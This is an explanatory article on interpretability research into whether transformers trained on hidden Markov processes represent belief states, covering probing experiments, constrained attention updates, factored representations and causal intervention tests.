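A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The next token and state depend only on the current state, and an observer sees only the tokens. Here is an HMM with two states:

- In the red state, it always emits 1. It then stays red half the time and turns blue half the time.
- In the blue state, it emits 1 and stays blue half the time. Otherwise, it emits 0 and turns red.

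The best an observer can do is assign a probability to each state, called a *belief state*, and update it after every token. Suppose red and blue are equally likely at first and the observer sees a 1. The process could have gone from red to red, from red to blue, or from blue to blue, and each has a probability of 1/4. Only the first ends in red, so the probability of red is now 1/3. The table continues the example:

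| Tokens so far | Probability of red | Probability of blue | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In general, let $\eta$ be the belief state as a row of probabilities. Let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving to state $j$, starting from state $i$. The update is

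$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of the token, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

In this example, the probability of red can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the possible belief states are points on a line. With three hidden states, they lie in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The pattern the belief states form is the *belief-state geometry* of the process.

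Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" knows only that the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next token has a 50% chance of being 0. But the token after that is certain to be 0 following "01", while it has a 75% chance of being 1 following "10".

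According to the theory, networks trained to predict the next token should represent belief states and not just next-token probabilities. A recurrent network carries forward a single running state, so it must represent belief states to predict as well as possible. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens directly, so the claim is a hypothesis for transformers.

### A fractal in the residual stream

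Shai and colleagues tested this with Mess3, an HMM with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state 90% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits the new state's own token 85% of the time. Each token updates the belief state in its own way, and repeatedly applying these three updates to their own results produces a fractal.

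They trained a four-layer transformer on ten-token sequences from Mess3. For every possible input, they recorded the final residual stream $a$ and calculated the correct belief state $b$. They then fitted a linear map by ordinary regression:

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

When they plotted the 64-dimensional activations through this map, the fractal appeared.

A regression with 64 inputs can fit many patterns, so the researchers checked the result with controls. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, keeping the target shape but breaking its link to the text, the map put every point near the centre of the triangle. Without shuffling, a map fitted on 20% of the data reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training as the model's predictions improved.

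*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) repeated the experiment with 16 networks and ten times as much training, and the map's error kept falling. In one network trained ten times longer still, the error later rose slightly and began to level off. A finite transformer can't compute the exact beliefs, so the network may have converged to an approximation.

The 2024 controls didn't include a comparison with the raw input. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports such a comparison, using two-layer transformers and HMMs with four hidden states. When the tokens gave clear evidence about the state, probes explained 92.5% of the variance in the beliefs. But probes on untrained networks were about as accurate, and a regression on the last four tokens was slightly more accurate. Training clearly improved the fit for Mess3, so these results don't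 account for the fractal.

A more basic limitation of Mess3 is that its next-token probabilities determine the belief state exactly, and the final layer has to produce those probabilities. A network that tracked only those probabilities could therefore show much the same fractal.

### Beliefs spread over several layers

The random-random-XOR process, or RRXOR, separates the two possibilities. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

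In the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on RRXOR, distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). This comparison is the better evidence that a transformer keeps information about the future beyond the next token.

However, the map recovered the whole shape only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers. Shai and colleagues explain that the final layer can discard differences that don't affect the next token, but this doesn't explain why the earlier layers also lacked the whole shape. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which could improve the fit.

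The theory doesn't require the beliefs to be linearly decodable either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So if the map had failed on every combination of layers, that would have counted against linear encoding but not necessarily against belief states.

### How attention approximates the update

Decoding a belief doesn't show how the network computed it. The exact update is sequential, because the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so attention at the tenth position can't use the same layer's output at the ninth.

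Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer could do instead. It can treat each token as a separate clue and add the clues up:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big( \Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi \big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before seeing any tokens, and $\Pr(S_d \mid z_s)$ is an observer's belief about the state at position $d$ after seeing only the token at position $s$. This is called a *constrained belief update*.

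In a version of Mess3 that changes state 30% of the time and emits the state's own token 60% of the time, state A has a probability of 1/3 before any tokens. A single "A" raises this to 0.6, an increase of 0.267. A token's effect is multiplied by 0.55 with each step, so an "A" one step earlier adds 0.147. After "AA", the constrained update gives 0.747, close to the exact answer of 0.735. After ten As, it gives 0.92, while the exact answer is 0.82, because it adds each token's effect separately without accounting for the evidence from earlier tokens.

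If attention works this way, attention to earlier tokens should fall by a factor of 0.55 per step, whatever the tokens are, and the value vectors for a given token should all point the same way. Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns in one-layer transformers. After attention but before the MLP, the activations formed the fractal that the constrained update predicts, which differs from the fractal of the true beliefs. The MLP then warped this fractal into the belief-state geometry.

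The researchers noticed how attention decayed before they derived the formula for it, so they did not predict everything in advance. The formula also got the direction of the first two positions' embeddings wrong, and it fitted less well when the states emitted their own tokens less than about 20% or more than about 60% of the time.

A more demanding prediction was that one attention head would not be enough for some sequences. If Mess3 changes state more than two-thirds of the time, seeing an "A" makes state A less likely one step later and more likely two steps later. The effect of an earlier token should therefore alternate between positive and negative with distance, which one head can't produce because attention shares can't be negative. Models with one head predicted these sequences worse and showed a distorted version of the predicted shape. With two heads whose value vectors pointed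 in opposite directions, the model could add and subtract, and its shape matched the prediction.

### The RRXOR counterexample

The constrained update doesn't extend to RRXOR, because in that process a single earlier token gives no information about the current state. Only combinations of tokens are informative, as with the two switches that illustrated synergy. The clues from earlier positions are therefore all zero, and so is their sum.

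Researchers at a 2025 hackathon derived this result and compared it with a four-layer transformer trained on RRXOR. The transformer predicted fairly well, with the lowest possible loss equal to 89% of its actual loss. In most heads of the last layer, attention still decreased with distance, and the value vectors clustered loosely by token. Both patterns resemble the Mess3 results, but the formula doesn't explain them for RRXOR. These findings are preliminary and come from one lightly trained network.

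The counterexample limits the account of attention rather than the theory of belief states. A network with several layers can combine two tokens in one layer and use the result in the next. An account that treats tokens as separate clues and combines them only once can't describe that, and nobody has derived the shapes that the intermediate activations of such a network should form.

### Several hidden processes at once

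In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) made exact predictions for a more general class of processes, called *generalised* HMMs. In these, the belief state can be any suitable vector, not just a list of probabilities, and the same update rule applies.

They ran five processes in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, such as "token 347". Nothing in the data labelled the parts. Each process has a belief state made up of three numbers, two of which can vary freely. A network could represent the five processes in either of these ways:

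- **Jointly**, with one number for every combination of states. There are $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and the numbers must satisfy one constraint, which leaves 242 dimensions.
- **Separately**, with two dimensions for each process, which makes 10.

If the processes are independent, the separate representation loses nothing, because the probability of any combination is just the product of its parts.

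After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. By the same measure, the theory predicts 10 dimensions if the network stores a separate belief about each process, and 135 if it stores a joint belief about all of them. The network in the main experiment had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint version, but the result was similar in networks with 480 dimensions. The dimensions for different processes were also nearly perpendicular to one another.

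The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and representing them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With higher noise, the activations later spread into more dimensions. This suggests that training favours separate beliefs at first, even when keeping them separate makes predictions worse.

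As in Mess3, the belief about each process corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next output. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how transformers arrange predictive information, but it doesn't test whether they store anything beyond what they need to predict the next token.

### Belief states in ordinary text

Nobody knows the hidden states behind English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring.

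A new 110-million-parameter transformer trained on the text represented the correct beliefs about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model scored 0.41 after training on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the model had learned how one state leads to the next. The two models scored the same up to the first change of direction in each document, when knowing the ring couldn't help.

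The evidence is weaker in large pretrained models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes and examined 13 candidates. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also produced a higher steering score than every random control. It seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person, but there is no known hidden process to compare it with.

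### A rival rule about what models store

A simpler rule is that a transformer stores a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires that feature. An independent researcher tested this rule in 2026 on small transformers trained on seven kinds of data, including music, flight records and the board game Othello.

Othello has been a standard test case since earlier researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves, without ever showing it a board, and found that probes could recover the contents of each square. Both theories can explain this, because the board determines which moves are legal next and also all the possible futures, which makes it the belief state for the game. In the 2026 test, probes again recovered the board much better from the trained network than from an untrained one. Copying activations from one game into another also shifted the network's moves towards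 those that fit the first game's board.

The rule's most distinctive claim is that unnecessary features should be absent. For mazes and web-server logs, the researcher published predictions before training the models. The table shows how much the probe's score improved over an untrained network, with 0.10 as the threshold for calling a feature present:

| Feature | Prediction | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
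| Starting cell of a maze, late in the path | Absent | 0.152 |
| Size of the first request in a web session | Present | 0.168 |
| Number of large responses so far in the session | Absent | 0.220 |

The starting cell should be irrelevant once the model knows its current cell and the goal, so the researcher predicted that the model wouldn't store it. After that prediction failed, the researcher added an exception for input tokens, which attention tends to copy forward whether or not they are useful. With this exception, the researcher correctly predicted that the web models would store the size of the first request. But the models also stored the number of large responses, which isn't an input token. The 0.220 is the improvement after controlling for position in the session, which could otherwise have revealed the count.

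These failures don't directly support belief states, because the stored information may be useful for prediction after all. The count may help show what kind of session it is, and a model that hasn't fully learned to solve mazes might benefit from knowing where the path began. It is hard to tell whether information is required for the next token when nobody has calculated the ideal prediction.

The theory of belief states also specifies which contexts a good predictor must distinguish, but it allows a network to store other information. This claim is safer than the 10-dimensional prediction, which would have been wrong if other information had taken up much of the variance.

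### What prediction in advance adds

A researcher who probes first and interprets afterwards can pick the most appealing result and ignore the rest. The Mess3 fractal was a much stricter test because the HMM alone determined where every point should go. The failed predictions about mazes and web logs were similarly useful because a published threshold kept the researcher from dismissing a score of 0.152 as negligible.

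Even with a fixed target, researchers can choose where to look for it. The calculated RRXOR shape didn't appear in the final layer or any other single layer, but researchers could also look for it in all the layers joined together. Predicting the layer as well would have made the test stronger.

Farrugia-Roberts made a small prediction of this kind during training. After the error began to rise at around 50 million steps, a simple model of a network approaching slightly wrong beliefs implied that the error would level off. It later began to do so, but the model didn't match the size of the changes.

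### Whether the network uses the beliefs

Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they hadn't tested whether the network uses the beliefs they decoded. Emneby and colleagues ran that test on the same Mess3 network. They changed the final activations so that the decoded belief moved to a new point in the triangle, and checked whether the next-token probabilities changed to match:

| How they found the directions | Error in reading beliefs | Error after changing beliefs |
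|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training on the effects of changes (DAS) | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression, the method used for the original fractal, recovered the beliefs most accurately, but changing the activations along its directions barely affected the output. More than 90% of its weight was on a direction in which the activations hardly vary. Testing on new data didn't reveal the problem, because ordinary regression was the most accurate there too. The penalised regression produced a visibly distorted triangle, but changing the activations along its directions affected the output mostly as the theory predicts.

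So the output does depend on belief information, but the directions that showed the beliefs most clearly were not the ones it depends on. In larger models, straight directions may not be enough. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models represent their beliefs about the mean and spread of a set of numbers on curved surfaces, and that changes to these representations have fewer side effects when they follow the curve.

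None of this shows that a network computes each belief from the previous one. Emneby and colleagues changed the activations after the last layer, when only the output remained to be calculated. Abdullah X's swaps also changed the output when the tokens gave clear evidence about the state, but they too came after the last layer. To test the update, an experimenter would have to change the belief at one position in an earlier layer and see whether the beliefs at later positions changed as they should under the HMM.

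One-layer transformers probably don't compute each belief from the previous one. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state hidden Markov model and found that it attended mostly to a few recent tokens. Its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. Like the constrained update, that predictor adds up separate contributions from individual tokens and doesn't use the previous belief.
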